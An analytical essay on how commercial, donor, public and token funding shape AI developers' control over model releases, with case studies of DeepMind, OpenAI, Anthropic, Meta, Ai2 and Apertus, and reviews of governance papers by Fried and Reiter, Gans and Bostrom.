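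When Anthropic called Mythos too dangerous to release, it also told customers how capable the model was. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, made this point after the export controls, saying that Anthropic had described its product as a munition, "called it a brand", and should not have been surprised when a government believed the description. When Anthropic introduced its trust in 2023, it called public benefit and commercial success "often strongly synergistic".

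The sceptic is right that these decisions did not ruin anyone, but the fact that revenue grew is weak evidence that caution caused the growth. Much of the growth came from businesses using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and these businesses may have cared little about military contracts. When Amodei refused the government on February 26, he knew it had many ways to hurt the company, and he could not have foreseen that Claude would top the app rankings two days later.

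A profitable decision can also show independence if the funders opposed it at the time. A case would settle the matter if a developer short of money refused a release that its main funder openly wanted, and gained no good publicity by refusing. No public case comes close. The nearest may be the delays at OpenAI, which earned no publicity when they happened, but too little is known about them.

| Decision | Who decided | What funders stood to lose | Evidence of independence from funders | Main unknown |
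|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 released in stages, 2019 | OpenAI | Almost nothing | Very weak | Whether it would have waited with a product to sell |
| Claude held back, 2022 | Anthropic | A possible early lead in chatbots | Moderate | Whether any investor objected |
| GPT-4 tested in Bing, 2022 | Microsoft | Nothing; the funder ran the test | Counts against it | Whether the contracts allowed it |
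| Military limits on Claude kept, February 2026 | Anthropic | A small contract, and possibly access to compute | Strongest, though the pressure came from the state | What investors said privately |
| Mythos Preview restricted, April 2026 | Anthropic, with advice from its trustees | Wider sales | Moderate | How much revenue it gave up |
| Fable 5 kept on sale until the government intervened, June 2026 | Anthropic, then the US government | Sales, if Anthropic had withdrawn it | None | Why Amazon warned officials |
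| Models delayed, dates not public | OpenAI's safety committee | Sales during the delay | Potentially strong | Which models, and for how long |
| Tests continued before the Hugging Face breach, summer 2026 | OpenAI staff | Time, if the tests had stopped | None | What the committee knew |
| Listing postponed, September 2026 | OpenAI | An early chance to sell shares | Weak; not a release decision | How much safety influenced it |

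## The same question under full purchase, donations and public money

If commercial funding makes developers lose control over their models, a lab that a company has bought outright should lose that control, and a lab funded by donations or taxes should keep it. Google DeepMind's history fits the first prediction fairly well. OpenAI's history fits the second less well, because its largest early donor asked for more power than Microsoft is known to have sought.

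### DeepMind under Google

In January 2014, Google paid $600 million for DeepMind, the London lab run by Demis Hassabis. Hassabis did not have to sell. Hodson writes in *DeepMind and Google* that the lab had plenty of cash and planned to fund its research by designing games. But Hassabis disliked the time and effort that fundraising took, according to *Book review*, a forum post about Sebastian Mallaby's biography of him. He also turned down a higher offer from Facebook.

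Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating terms that would keep the lab independent. A source familiar with the deal told Hodson that the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which gave an Ethics Board control of any core AGI technology DeepMind built. Another source said all three founders sat on the board.

The agreement resembled the AGI clause in OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft, because both tried to keep a funder from controlling the most powerful technology and did much less to limit its control over less powerful technology. But Google also owned the company. In Grossman and Hart's theory, an owner keeps every power that a contract does not give away, and this agreement is known to have given away only one.

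DeepMind's health work showed how much control Google had as the lab's owner. In 2016 the lab set up a division to build Streams, an app to warn doctors when a patient was getting worse. The app needed hospital records, so Mustafa Suleyman, one of the lab's founders, appointed a panel of independent reviewers. In November 2018 Google announced its own health division. Within a week DeepMind said that the Streams team would move there, and the panel closed. Google could move the product to a part of the company that the panel did not review, so it did not have to overrule the reviewers.

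By then the founders were trying to make DeepMind independent of Google. Hassabis and Suleyman recruited the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards this, and lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to agree, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026). DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017. At that rate, $1 billion would have covered less than three years of losses, even if Google's parent company, Alphabet, had kept buying £54 million of DeepMind's services a year.

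The founders also suggested a legal structure like a nonprofit's, arguing that no single company should control such powerful AI. Google replied that this made no sense given how much it had spent on the lab, according to a report quoted in *DeepMind and Google Brain are merging*. Singh (2021) reports in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* that the talks ended in April 2021. Hassabis told staff that an ethics board made up mainly of senior Google executives would review their work, Fudzilla (2021) reported. The fate of the earlier agreement is not publicly known.

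OpenAI later got out of some of Microsoft's terms, partly by finding other investors and cloud companies. DeepMind could not do the same, because its only shareholder would have had to agree to bring them in.

### Publication and military use at DeepMind

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former staff, reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months. One researcher, quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), could not imagine the company publishing its work on transformers today. Google published the transformer design in 2017, and nearly all large language models now use it. DeepMind also held back papers that made Google's models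 look weak or exposed flaws in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who left that March after seven years, gave a similar account under his own name in *Career Update* (2025). He wrote that he had published only by forcing his papers through "regardless of what the rules say". He blamed DeepMind's leadership and did not mention pressure from Alphabet. He then joined Anthropic, which also has commercial funders, because he believed it would let him publish safety research.

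Competition may explain these restrictions better than ownership does. OpenAI had no parent company in 2023, but it published almost nothing about how it built GPT-4 and gave competition as one of its reasons.

The same caution applies to Google's deal with the Pentagon in April 2026, in which Google agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic had refused this kind of term. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia signed similar agreements. A developer can therefore accept such terms without having an owner.

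Google seems to have given up more control than OpenAI in its deal with the Pentagon. OpenAI says it kept "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, while Google agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Alex Turner, a DeepMind scientist, complained that Google "can't veto usage".

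DeepMind's staff had little influence on the result. More than 600 Google employees signed a letter against the deal. *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a forum post, describes a 25-page proposal its author wrote, with contract language and oversight mechanisms that Google could have offered instead. He sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff, but nothing came of it before Google signed. In 2018, employee protests had made Google abandon Project Maven, a military contract, and promise not to build AI for weapons, but Google removed that promise from its website in February 2025. Staff told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had since weakened their bargaining power, which suggests that the kind of employee revolt that restored Altman at OpenAI depends a good deal on the job market.

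DeepMind, which had asked to become a separate company, no longer has its own chief executive. Hassabis gave up that post in August 2026 and became chairman. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, runs the lab as a senior vice president and reports to Google's chief executive (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Two people told Albergotti (2026, *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*) that Hassabis was not pushed out.

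Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left at the same time to found a public benefit corporation, Discovery Loop. He said working outside a public company would let his team make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. Discovery Loop will depend on Alphabet, a founding investor, for money and compute, but Alphabet does not own it outright as it does DeepMind.

### Owners who give models away

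Corporate owners sometimes release their models for others to use. The Chinese lab DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, whose co-founder, Liang Wenfeng, started the lab in 2023 with the fund's money. In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model. The licence lets anyone use, change and sell R1. Liang had said in 2024 that he had no immediate plans to raise outside money. High-Flyer earned its income from trading, so DeepSeek did not have to sell access to its models to survive.

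Meta's reasons were similar. It makes its money from advertising, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in 2024 that publishing its Llama models would not undercut its revenue, because selling access to AI was not its business. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) recounts that Meta had released Llama models since February 2023, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally kept their most advanced weights private. Owners therefore use their control over release differently depending on how they make their money, and they can change their minds.

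Meta has changed its approach to releasing models several times in 2026. Its first Muse model was closed, which worried developers who had built products on Llama, according to *Life After Llama*. Its releases since then have followed no consistent rule.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Release terms |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April | Closed |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | Early August | Closed at launch; Meta promised the weights five days later |
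| Muse Glimmer | August 10 | Open weights, under a licence that allows commercial use |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Early September | Closed; Meta would not say whether it would publish the weights |
| Muse Wonder | October | Closed |
| Muse Spark Open | October | Open weights |

*Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) describes the August releases, and *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) covers the uncertainty over Spark 1.3. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that by October Meta was publishing a strong model but not a stronger one, Muse Wonder.

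Zuckerberg presented the return to open weights as a way for American models to compete with Chinese ones, and asked for lower regulatory barriers, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). Patience also sees a commercial purpose in the return, as a way for Meta to distribute its AI on hardware it doesn't control. Meta also announced an independent board-level structure to govern model releases. That structure has not yet been seriously tested, and Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes that elect Meta's directors. The public shareholders who own most of Meta could not have stopped him from opening or closing the models.

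### A donor who wanted control

When OpenAI's founders decided in 2017 that they needed a for-profit company, Elon Musk wanted control of it. The others disagreed, and he left the board in 2018 (Michigan Public, *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, 2026).

OpenAI has published many of the emails. By its account, Musk asked for a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. Musk wrote that his control would be temporary. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, replied that the proposed structure could still leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk answered that he would "no longer fund OpenAI" until the others committed to staying. OpenAI says that Hoffman paid for salaries and running costs in the meantime. Musk then proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company, which would have paid for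 its research.

Musk asked for a majority of the shares, which the mission did not require. Only weeks later, he emailed the others that they should either leave and start something of their own or continue as a nonprofit, and that he would be a fool to provide free funding for their start-up. A donor who cared about the mission might have written the same thing, but Musk's earlier request counts against that kinder reading.

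The court that dismissed Musk's claims in 2026 did not decide whether his donations had given him any legal rights. In 2017 his power came from being able to stop giving, as Pfeffer and Salancik would predict. That power failed because OpenAI found other money, first from Hoffman and then, in 2019, from Microsoft. Commercial funding helped OpenAI stay independent of a donor, but OpenAI then came to depend on Microsoft's computers.

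### Models built with public and philanthropic money

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is a Seattle nonprofit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014. It makes the Olmo language models and publishes their weights, training data and code. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation promised Ai2 $75 million over five years to build open models for scientists, and Nvidia promised $77 million, largely as computing technology. Even for this public project, about half the promised support comes from a company that sells chips to nearly every AI lab. Ai2 released the third generation of Olmo that November.

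Switzerland paid for its model, Apertus, mostly with taxes. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, trained it on a public supercomputer in Lugano and released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The board that governs the universities had assigned 20 million francs, about $25 million, to the wider research programme for 2025 to 2028, not counting the supercomputer. The developers published everything needed to reproduce the model. They also excluded text from websites that had asked AI companies not to use it, even when the request came after the text had been collected.

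Neither project had to earn back its costs, and no investor could press for an early launch. But the funders still influenced release because they were paying for openness, and a grant for an open model largely settles the release decision before anyone has tested it. Ai2 could presumably withhold Olmo if it turned out to be dangerous, but would then fail to deliver what the grant was for. Public funders can also withdraw their money, as the National Science Foundation did in 2025 when it cancelled more than a thousand research grants, many of them because they no longer matched the government's priorities.

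These budgets are tiny by commercial standards. OpenAI's March 2026 funding round was about 800 times the size of Ai2's five-year award. That award would pay for roughly a day and a half of the capacity Anthropic is due to receive from SpaceXAI.

Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, wrote in October that without Muse Spark Open and one other new American model, more than 20 open Chinese models would be better than the best Western ones. Olmo and Apertus must therefore be behind all of those. They remain useful to researchers who need to see what went into a model, which DeepSeek and Meta do not fully disclose. But their freedom from investors is weak evidence about what would happen to a nonprofit with a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, because neither project has had such a model to withhold.

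### Raising money with tokens

Ben Goertzel, a researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, wants to avoid corporate owners altogether. He argues that no single company or government should control AGI, so its development should be spread across a network that many people own. His organisation, SingularityNET, runs a network where many developers can offer AI services. It raised money by selling digital tokens that people can trade or use to pay for those services.

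He also thinks commercial funding narrows research. In Info-Tech Research Group's *Godfather of AGI on Why Big Tech Innovation Is Over*, he says a company under pressure to deliver new products will keep improving what already sells. His example is predictive coding, a way of training neural networks that might let them learn continually instead of in one enormous run. Academic papers have reported good results, but he says no large technology company is trying to make it work at scale. He concedes that nobody else has done so yet either.

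In 2024 SingularityNET and two other projects, Fetch and Ocean Protocol, agreed to combine their tokens. The combined tokens were worth about $4.2 billion, according to The Jim Rutt Show's *Ben Goertzel and Trent McConaghy on a Crypto Merger for AGI/ASI*. That was the market value of tokens that mostly belonged to other people, so it was much less useful to the alliance than $4.2 billion in the bank. The three organisations kept separate managers, and none could give the others orders. The alliance also needed large exchanges to cooperate, even to change the token's trading symbol. Ocean left in October 2025 and then quarrelled publicly with Fetch over token sales.

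Goertzel openly says that his annual AGI conference has not produced a major product, though it now has small demonstrations, such as a logic system that steers a robot and another that proposes hypotheses in biology. Five years earlier it had almost none. The proposal doesn't remove the commercial motive. People who buy tokens usually hope the price will rise, and where votes are proportional to holdings, a rich buyer can gain control much as they would by buying shares.

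### What publishing the weights gives up

A developer can also take a model out of its funder's control by publishing the weights. People who download them can modify the model, as eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI* (2026) notes of Muse Glimmer, and no later owner can recall their copies. AI Tool Briefing's *Meta's Muse Spark Drops* reports that Llama 4 stayed available when Meta turned to closed models in April.

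Suppose Fernhill publishes the weights of the model that has been earning it $100 million a year. Corrigan could then buy the whole lab and still have no power over how anybody uses the model. If customers started running the model themselves and Fernhill's revenue fell to $30 million, Corrigan's 10% share would also fall, from $10 million to $3 million. A careful funder would therefore ask for a veto over open-weight releases before paying. Microsoft apparently had something like one until October 2025.

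The developer gives up its own control at the same time. A licence can forbid certain uses, but the developer cannot cut off someone who ignores it. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted a Llama model for military intelligence work, which Meta's terms prohibited. Others can also remove safeguards inside the model. In 2023 Simon Lermen and two colleagues removed most of the safety training from a large Llama 2 model for less than $200. In 2025 the search company Perplexity used further training to make DeepSeek's R1 answer questions that the Chinese government censors. Many people welcomed that change, but a criminal could use similar methods to make a model help with an attack.

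Apertus has a milder version of the problem. Its developers may receive requests to delete personal data that the model has memorised, but they cannot edit copies of the model that other people hold. Instead, they publish a filter for the model's output and ask users to download a new version every six months, though users can ignore the request.

The harm could be much greater with a model that finds and exploits software flaws. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours because it had not published the weights. If it had, the government's export controls might have deterred some companies from using the model, but neither Anthropic nor the government could have removed it from a criminal's computer. The law would still limit some users, as would the price of the machines needed to run the largest models. Small models such as Muse Glimmer have fewer such limits.

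Withholding a model is easier to undo than publishing it, because a lab can publish later what it holds back today. This is a strong reason to wait when nobody knows how dangerous the model is. But a lab that expects its funder to take over soon may lose the option to publish later. Its researchers might publish a model early to stop the funder from locking it away, even though they couldn't withdraw it if publishing proved to be a mistake. Meta's practice in October of publishing one model while keeping a stronger one avoids some of this risk, but it leaves Meta's best model under the control of whoever controls Meta.

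## Whether independence from investors serves the mission

Suppose Fernhill gives every release decision to a committee that Corrigan can neither appoint nor dismiss. Corrigan loses its influence over releases, but the public benefits only if the committee decides better than Corrigan would have. The committee might still give in to commercial pressure, or use its independence so badly that it damages both the lab and its mission. If it holds back a model, a competitor might sell a similar one.

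### How a mission wears away

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* traces the phrase "amoral drift" to a 2017 paper by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who had listed companies in mind. In their account, shareholders prefer a company to behave well, but only to the extent that they feel responsible for what it does. A bidder that plans to drop the company's costly standards can afford to offer a high price for it. A shareholder with 100 of a million shares will almost never decide whether the bid succeeds, so even one who dislikes the plan will sell. Directors foresee such bids and lower the standards themselves to stay in control. They also tend to think that the law requires them to maximise profit, so the drift can happen without a bidder.

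Hart and Zingales suggested that a founder could protect a company's standards with charter provisions, shares with unequal votes or a board like a charitable foundation's. These all take power away from shareholders, and OpenAI and Anthropic adopted versions of them. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that these measures overlook employees and suppliers. A start-up can rarely borrow from banks and cannot pay scarce researchers and cloud companies enough in cash, so it pays them partly in shares. Engineers paid only a salary and suppliers waiting for payment want the company to be stable, but once they own shares, they have much more to gain if a risk succeeds. Unlike ordinary shareholders, they can also cripple the company by leaving. The chapter offers this only as a speculative explanation for the revolt at OpenAI.

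The chapter's first remedy is to link employees' shares to safety. Some companies already grant shares whose number depends on how well the company has done after three years. An AI developer could grant more shares if it met its safety goals and fewer if it had accidents. But safety is hard to measure, and a board that is drifting from the mission might set easy targets. Research on executive pay has found that executives nearly always meet their environmental and social targets. The chapter therefore suggests using an outside referee instead, similar to Anthropic's trust. Three years is also too short if today's research causes harm in twenty years, but few recruits would wait twenty years to be paid.

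The other remedy is a special kind of debt, which would let a developer pay its staff and suppliers in cash. One type of bond would not have to be repaid if the developer kept its social promises. Another, called "flexible low yield paper", is a cheap loan that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission.

Suppose Fernhill has borrowed on terms that turn the loan into a fifth of its shares if it abolishes its release committee, leaving its existing owners with four fifths of the company. If abolishing the committee raised Fernhill's value by 10 per cent, the owners' stake would be worth 88 per cent of what it was before (ignoring the cancelled debt), so they would keep the committee. If it raised the value by 50 per cent, their stake would be worth 120 per cent, and the loan would not deter them. Anthropic's valuation nearly quadrupled between February and November 2026, so a penalty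 that looks large when a developer signs the contract may soon be too small. The chapter raises a different concern, that few lenders would accept such terms. It concludes that if the public thinks AI is seriously dangerous, it should not leave the problem to private contracts.

The theory does not easily explain why some companies turn down money. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms when its employees had more to lose than ever. The chapter also cites research on companies controlled by foundations, which are common in parts of Europe. These companies have been fairly profitable, and scholars think they can keep to a mission. Separating the foundation's directors from the company's managers seems to help, but OpenAI has mostly not done this.

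It is also too easy to see drift where there is none, because a company that relaxes a rule for a good reason looks much like one that relaxes it for money. Employees' share sales could help distinguish the two. If staff become more willing to accept delays soon after selling most of their shares, while colleagues who could not sell do not, the shares were probably influencing them. If selling makes no difference, the chapter is probably wrong about the cause.

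### Ben & Jerry's and the danger of doing too much

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026), both at Harvard, use the term "self-appointed mission guardians" for people who can override investors and who choose their own successors, such as Anthropic's trustees and the OpenAI Foundation's directors. They argue that guardians, usually criticized for doing too little, may also do too much and harm both investors and the mission. The paper's main example is Ben & Jerry's. Fried has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper discusses.

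Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and ran it partly to support progressive causes. By 1999 its shares had fallen by nearly half from their peak, and in 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever bought it. To get the deal, Unilever accepted an unusual board with eleven seats. Unilever filled two of them. The other nine directors chose their own successors and could be removed only if they requested it as a group. The board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and for the integrity of its brand. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations.

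The board and Unilever kept their disagreements private for about twenty years. The board says, for example, that its objections stopped Unilever from closing a Vermont factory in 2008.

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's board, led by Anuradha Mittal, decided over Unilever's objections to end sales in Israeli-occupied territory. Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who made and sold its ice cream in Israel, when it expired at the end of 2022. Under Israeli law, Zinger could not sell in Israel while refusing to sell in the settlements. The chief executive also promised that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel under a different arrangement, and the board publicly disowned the statement.

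At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Unilever's shares soon lost almost $10 billion in value, although the company had also just published disappointing results. The board had tried to stop sales in Israel and the occupied territory, but Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream there under its Hebrew and Arabic names.

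The board sued Unilever, settled, and sued again in 2024. Unilever meanwhile moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, and completed the split in December 2025. Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit that removed Mittal and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, which left only the two directors appointed by the owner. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court for permission to challenge these changes.

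Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", because the directors hurt investors and also achieved the opposite of what they wanted. The second claim is more convincing than the first, since the poor results probably explain some of the fall in Unilever's shares. But the directors failed partly because they had too little power for what they were attempting. They could announce the end of a licence, but Unilever controlled the business and could give Zinger what he needed to carry on.

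A committee that only has to stop a release is in a better position, because the company does not have to do anything new. But OpenAI's committee could face a similar problem if Microsoft's licence lets it sell models that OpenAI is withholding.

### What the case implies for OpenAI and Anthropic

Fried and Reiter's second example is the dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023. When OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die, one replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. After Altman's return, several researchers who were reportedly more concerned about safety left and started competing companies. OpenAI may have become less safe as a result.

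This is weaker evidence of overreach than the ice cream case. The later review blamed a breakdown in trust, and Fried and Reiter accept that the directors may have had reasons other than safety. Ordinary boards also dismiss chief executives they distrust. Fried and Reiter doubt that directors answerable to people with money at stake would have gone so far. Their view is plausible but impossible to check.

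Fried and Reiter consider OpenAI riskier for investors than Anthropic, partly because the OpenAI Foundation must serve only the mission, while Anthropic's trust may give weight to profit. Under the Anthropic charter they examined, some decisions could require either 61 per cent of the directors or the vote of a director chosen by investors. The trust's four directors make up only 57 per cent of the board, so they would need another director's vote.

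Fried and Reiter also read OpenAI's certificate as letting the holders of two thirds of the shares the Foundation doesn't own remove a director. That would be much easier than winning two thirds of all shares over the Foundation's opposition. They still think the power matters little, because the Foundation would choose the replacement.

Fried and Reiter do not expect another crisis at OpenAI soon. The company has new directors, and the public would gain less if OpenAI held back now that its competitors have caught up. Engineers could also take a shelved project to another company. Fried and Reiter are more worried about the long run, because nobody at Unilever in 2000 could have guessed what the Ben & Jerry's board would be fighting about in 2021.

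They found the "kill switch", their name for the shareholders' original power to override the trust, the most reassuring thing about Anthropic. They thought investors would hesitate to use it if humanity were really in danger, but that the threat of its use would discourage trustees from acting unreasonably. They also expected a stock market listing to dilute the founders' shares, making it harder for the founders to block it.

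Anthropic's listing seems to have changed the switch. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees together now hold the power to overrule the trust. Outside investors therefore appear to have lost the protection that Fried and Reiter relied on, and by the same reasoning Anthropic's shares have become riskier for them. But the founders and employees also have a lot of money at stake.

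Two cases, one of which went twenty years without an open conflict, cannot show how often guardians overreach. A list of public disasters also omits the times guardians quietly prevented harm. For example, the delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested led to no known revolt by staff or investors. If OpenAI published its reasons for the delays and what it fixed during them, outsiders could start to judge whether they were justified. Delays that led to the repair of serious faults would count in favour of guardians, while needless delays that drove staff to less careful competitors would support Fried and Reiter.

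### Whether a careful developer can win

Fried and Reiter also doubt that guardians at one or two companies would do the public much good, because other companies would take the opportunities those companies gave up. The economist Joshua Gans had already built a formal model of a similar problem. In *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?*, Gans (2025) concludes that it cannot.

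He starts from assumptions that favour the careful developer. He assumes that AGI is possible and dangerous, but that a safe version can exist and costs little more to build. In his scenario, some funders will accept lower profits to get the safe version. The developer they fund wants people to use as little unrestricted AGI as possible, but it has to cover its costs. Commercial companies can also build AGI, at considerable expense, and want only profit. Some customers will pay more for an unrestricted product, while others do not care which version they buy.

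*Would OpenAI's High-Minded Goals have ever worked?* sets out the steps of the argument, which the invented numbers here illustrate. Suppose 100 businesses want an AGI system. Thirty of them would pay $10 million for an unrestricted version but only $4 million for a safe one. The other seventy would pay $4 million for either. Fernhill refuses to sell the unrestricted version, so it can earn at most $400 million, even without competitors. A commercial company with the market to itself would sell both versions, charging thirty customers $10 million and seventy $4 million, and earn $580 million.

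If the system costs $300 million to develop, the commercial company would make a profit of $280 million if it finished first, and Fernhill would make $100 million if it did. The commercial company can therefore justify spending more on the race, and Gans expects it to win.

Fernhill might still develop AGI first by chance. If the other company could then earn only $200 million by competing, it would not spend $300 million to enter the market, and Fernhill would have kept unrestricted AGI out of use. Gans thinks it more likely that the other company could cover its costs. It would then enter the market and sell only the unrestricted version.

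Competition would lower the price of that version, so more people would use it than if the commercial company had no competitor. Fernhill could not solve this by changing its own prices, because high prices would make no difference and low ones would lead its competitor to cut prices further. If competition is inevitable, Fernhill therefore does best by its own standards by not trying hard to win, and the commercial company gets there first anyway.

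An earlier working version of the paper, *Can Socially-Minded Governance Control the AGI Beast?*, said that a careful developer had "neither the incentive nor ability" to minimise the use of unrestricted products once it faced competition. The published version is slightly less bleak, saying that the developer could do so, but only at a "prohibitive financial cost". A funder willing to accept enormous losses might therefore change the result. Gans thinks that lasting safety would require a global, government-run project.

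A critic could question Gans's assumption that customers pay more for unrestricted AI, since Anthropic earns billions of dollars from models that refuse some requests, and many businesses may prefer them. The assumption that harm depends on how much unrestricted AGI people end up using is more open to challenge, because it ignores the value of delay if others use the time to prepare. For example, the restriction of Mythos Preview gave software companies about two months to repair their products, and a competitor's later release would not undo those repairs. A careful developer could also use the time to help governments write rules for everyone, which the steps Gans describes do not include.

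*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reports more mixed results from a model in which companies divide their resources between speed and safety. Spreading the same resources over more companies makes the race faster and AGI more dangerous if it arrives. Above a critical market size, companies race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. But letting companies commit themselves in advance, or adding a cautious public competitor, can sometimes improve the outcome. Whether a careful developer can help depends on the kind of race it is in.

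Each time a developer holds back a model, researchers could record how soon a comparable one goes on general sale and how many serious faults others repair before then. If competitors sell comparable models within weeks and hardly anybody has used the delay to repair faults, Gans will be right in practice, even if his measure of harm is too narrow.

### Letting everyone invest

The philosopher Nick Bostrom favours keeping investors involved in AI development. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that AGI be developed by one or more companies whose shares people and governments all over the world can buy. The host government would set the safety rules, and could stop a company from releasing a dangerous product or halt the development of more advanced models until the company met its standards. The company would decide everything else, and its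 shareholders would influence it in the usual ways. Bostrom thinks the present system already roughly resembles this, so he mainly wants to make it more open and protect it from nationalisation.

In one version, a single American company has three classes of shares, which carry one, ten and a thousand votes per share. Anybody can buy the first class, but only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI can buy the other two. Even rival governments can invest, with each country perhaps limited to 20 per cent. The American government promises not to seize the company, and the company puts some of its data centres abroad to make seizure harder.

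Bostrom expects property law to hold up better under strain than an institution invented for AGI. Powerful people who owned shares would have a reason to defend the arrangement, and foreign rivals who could share in the profits might be less eager to race. The plan also requires little of those who already have power, so they might agree to it in time.

Bostrom also argues that a shareholder-owned company would be fairer than an American state project. Americans are about 4.2 per cent of the world's population, so even if they all shared equally in the project, everyone else would have nothing. That gives a Gini coefficient of about 0.96, on a scale where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything. He estimates that the figure for share ownership worldwide is 0.90 to 0.92, which is only a little better, although taxes on the company's profits would spread the benefits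 further.

The obvious objection is that most people in poor countries could not afford a meaningful stake. Bostrom agrees but asks which realistic alternative would give them more influence, and suggests that governments and charities could buy shares on their behalf. A commenter on the forum version of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* objected to the windfall for founders and early investors, who in the commenter's view had made a catastrophe more likely. According to the forum post *Open global investment comparisons and criticisms*, other critics say that the plan will not work or will not do enough. Bostrom generally answers that he means the plan as a feasible compromise for a transitional period. That reasonably answers people who want a perfectly fair system, but it does not address the windfall, because founders and early investors could keep their fortunes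 after the transition ends.

Wide ownership also does not guarantee wide control. If one share in a hundred carried a thousand votes and the rest carried one each, the owners of that 1 per cent would have 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom says votes should ideally be widely spread as well. But if Hart and Zingales are right that shareholders with a tiny vote do not feel responsible for what their company does, spreading votes could make matters worse.

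Bostrom thinks shareholders in an AGI company would care about more than their profits, because its products would affect the rest of their lives. Someone with $1,000 of shares would lose far more in a catastrophe than they could gain from a successful release, but they would have little reason to spend an evening studying a resolution that their vote would not decide. A national investment fund with 5 per cent of the company would have a much better reason to study it, so the plan may depend on a few large shareholders.

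It depends even more on the government. American officials got Fable 5 withdrawn within a day. Wide ownership is supposed to protect AI companies from expropriation, but as ownership spreads, it may also become harder for officials to stop a release, because more voters and pension funds will lose money whenever they do. A government that had bought shares itself, as Bostrom's plan allows, would lose money too. Investors might also say that a long halt broke the promise not to seize the company, since it could cost them almost as much as a seizure.

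Anthropic's listing should provide some evidence about this. If its large shareholders support strict rules on release even when the rules lower the share price, Bostrom's plan will look more promising. If they lobby against the rules, more investors will mean more opposition to the safeguards the plan relies on.
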